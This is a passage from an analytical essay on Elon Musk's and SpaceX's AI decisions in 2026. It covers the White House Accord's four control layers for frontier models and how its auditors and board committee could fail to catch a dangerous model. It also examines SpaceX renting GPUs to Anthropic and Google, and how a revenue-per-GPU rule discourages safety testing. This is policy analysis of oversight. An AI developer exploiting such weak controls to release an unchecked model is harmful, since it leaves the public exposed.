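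Musk could also have defended the proposal in Washington. President Trump disliked it, and Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that he pushed back on calls for new AI safety rules. As a major backer of Trump's 2024 campaign, Musk had better access to the president than most supporters of a slowdown. Arguing with Trump in public might have reduced that influence, so doing it would have been good evidence that Musk meant what he wrote on 12 September. Instead, he moved closer to Trump's position in the following weeks. He signed Trump's voluntary accord on 29 September, and on 4 October he announced that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) reports that the change followed Trump's wish to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

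### The White House Accord

Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It is two pages long, including the signatures. According to Mascellino, the companies agreed that anyone who trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release, including checks that it does not hack other systems;
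- an internal team that tests whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes the faults;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

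Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. It has no penalties and adds no legal requirements, and none of its four practices limits how fast a company may advance AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the White House's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Musk signed the accord seventeen days after agreeing that AI should advance more slowly. But Amodei signed too, and later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. He could reasonably accept those steps and keep asking for more.

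The similarity is limited. Amodei's evaluators would work inside the company all year, with an employee's access, and could examine the training process. An auditor under the accord has to judge whether the company's controls work, and could do so in a short visit using whatever documents the company provides. SpaceX's own safety framework of June 2026 contains no published figure at which the company must stop, so an auditor could find that every control works and still be unable to tell whether a model is too dangerous to release.

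A board committee can do less at SpaceX than at most companies and could hardly overrule Musk, because he can normally outvote everyone else and replace the directors. It could still help by putting warnings in writing, which would make it harder for him to say later that nobody had told him.

His signature is weak evidence of his intentions, as it was in 2023, because both a conditional supporter and a rival would have signed. Six competitors signed, the president was in the room, and refusing would have been awkward for a company that sells rockets to the government. However, outsiders can check some of what the companies agreed to, and in early December they learned when they could do so. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that task force officials met the six companies and set a deadline for appointing an external auditor. Stan (2026),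 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the deadline as 31 December 2026 and adds that the companies set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, gives 31 January 2027 for the minimum standards.

If SpaceX names a well-qualified auditor by New Year and lets the auditor publish its findings, Musk will have done more for verification than he did in the three years after the pause letter. Meeting the deadline alone would show much less, because SpaceX chooses its own auditor, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Missing the deadline would only embarrass SpaceX. But if SpaceX wrote the accord's four practices into its own safety framework, California could fine it under SB 53 for ignoring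 them.

### Selling compute to competitors

On November 23, The New York Times reported that Musk had told his engineers SpaceX was falling behind in AI and that renting out its computing power earned more than using it for Grok. "The only thing that matters for competitiveness is revenue per GPU, not benchmarks," Musk wrote (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*). He added that a company that can't pay for its GPUs either goes bankrupt or becomes a computer rental company. SpaceX did not comment.

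The New York Times had seen internal messages, so this account is better supported than the recollections of the August meeting with Cursor's staff. IT之家's Chinese summary, *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), describes a group chat with several hundred of the AI unit's engineers. In August Musk briefly renamed the chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". He made some engineers report every week on why they needed expensive GPUs. He called wasting GPUs while the company was behind a betrayal of the team, and warned that he might fire anyone who did it.

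SpaceX has two large tenants. The terms come from the companies' own filings, as IT之家 reports them.

| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Period | agreements signed and amended from May to October 2026, running to 2029 | October 2026 to June 2029 |
| Monthly payment | about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, expected in December 2026 | $920 million |
| Total | up to $120.5 billion | about $30 billion, if Google pays for all 33 months |
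| Chips | no public number | about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs |

Ehsan, following the New York Times, puts Google's payment at about $800 million a month. The larger figure comes from SpaceX's filing and is probably more accurate. Anthropic's total is very uncertain because either side can leave on 90 days' notice after initial terms that end in January and March 2027.

At full delivery, the two tenants would together pay about $4 billion a month, or $12 billion a quarter. SpaceX's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $14.6 billion, of which $7.6 billion came from AI services and infrastructure. The rent would more than cover what SpaceX was investing in AI at the start of the year. The company now has a way to make money from its data centres that doesn't depend on the quality of Grok.

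Google's contract also sets a price of $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, or about $8,400 per chip. If SpaceX trained a model on that many chips for three months, it would give up about $2.8 billion in rent, more than five times Epoch AI's estimate of what it cost to train Grok 4. The chips Google rents may be faster, so the same model would need fewer of them. To justify training the next Grok instead of renting out the chips, Musk would have to expect the model to be worth more than the lost rent.

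### Caution or revenue

SpaceX has cut back some of its AI work. According to Ehsan, it closed its AI companions project in September. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk also sidelined Grok Imagine, which makes pictures and video. Someone who had read only "Dario is right" might take these cuts, or any delay to the next large Grok, for restraint.

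The timing suggests a financial motive, since Musk had started renting out chips in May and named the chat in August, both before Amodei's essay. In the published parts of his message to staff, he wrote about revenue and bankruptcy but not danger. SpaceX also moved engineers from Digital Optimus, a project to build AI workers, to work on Grok's core abilities. A company worried about the pace of progress would have slowed the main model and protected harmless side projects, but SpaceX did the reverse. In November it announced plans to invest $74 billion in data centres in Arizona and Texas.

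Musk's defenders can fairly say that messages about budgets are a poor guide to his views on extinction, and that people often have two reasons for one decision. For the same reason, a pause in training Grok would no longer be strong evidence of caution. Suppose a cautious owner in his position had a 60% chance of stopping a large training run and an owner who cared only about profit had a 50% chance, since either could rent out the chips. Stopping would then raise the probability that he is the cautious one from 50% to only about 55%. The same decision would have been much stronger evidence in early 2025, when xAI was staking its future on Grok 3 and had no such customers for its chips.

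Leaving the chips idle would be more convincing, as would using them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Musk's rule about revenue per GPU discourages both. Safety tests occupy GPUs and earn nothing. Engineers have to justify those GPUs every week to Musk, who threatens to fire people for waste, so they have a reason to keep the tests short. He may not have intended this, and could correct it by exempting safety work.

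Renting to competitors also changes what a slowdown would do. If SpaceX trained less and rented the spare chips to Anthropic, the total computation going into AI would stay about the same, and more of it would go to a company at the frontier. If Anthropic pays the same price per chip as Google, its $3.1 billion a month would rent about 370,000 GPUs. Even if each were no faster than an H100, that is nearly a third of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Musk sold Amodei the means to advance faster in the same year that the two agreed AI was advancing too fast.

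Both Anthropic and Musk have a defence. If Musk had refused, Anthropic would have looked for chips elsewhere, though it might have found fewer or got them later. It can also use the chips to serve customers and study safety. Musk's best argument is that renting them out moves computing power from a developer with poor safety practices to one with better ones. The Future of Life Institute's experts had ranked Anthropic far above xAI that summer. If the chips will train someone's frontier model anyway, Anthropic's is probably the safer one. Musk would have to accept that this argument is also a criticism of Grok, and it is weaker if he later uses the rent to build more data centres for Grok.

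The contracts also reversed Musk's interest in a general slowdown. In 2023 he could have gained time and lost almost nothing if the leading AI companies had stopped, but by the autumn of 2026 he earned more when they grew. If pacing led Anthropic to rent a fifth less, SpaceX would lose about $620 million a month, or $7.4 billion a year, more than twice what its AI segment took in during 2025. His endorsement on 12 September arguably deserves more credit than his signature on the pause letter because it went against his business interests. However, he was also agreeing in public with the head of his largest customer, which rarely hurts a business, and his reply did not reduce what that customer would rent.

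Musk now has a stronger means of slowing AI than signing a letter. The owner of a data centre knows how many chips a tenant has and how much electricity they use, though not necessarily what they are computing. He could offer to share that information with the evaluators who check on Anthropic, and could give Google access to new chips only if it admits evaluators too. From early 2027 he can also end Anthropic's contracts on 90 days' notice. Using that power against a single tenant would look like an attack on a competitor, and Anthropic would move its work elsewhere as soon as it could. But few people would doubt that he wanted to slow AI if he offered the same terms to every tenant and applied them to Grok as well, because he would be risking billions of dollars a month.
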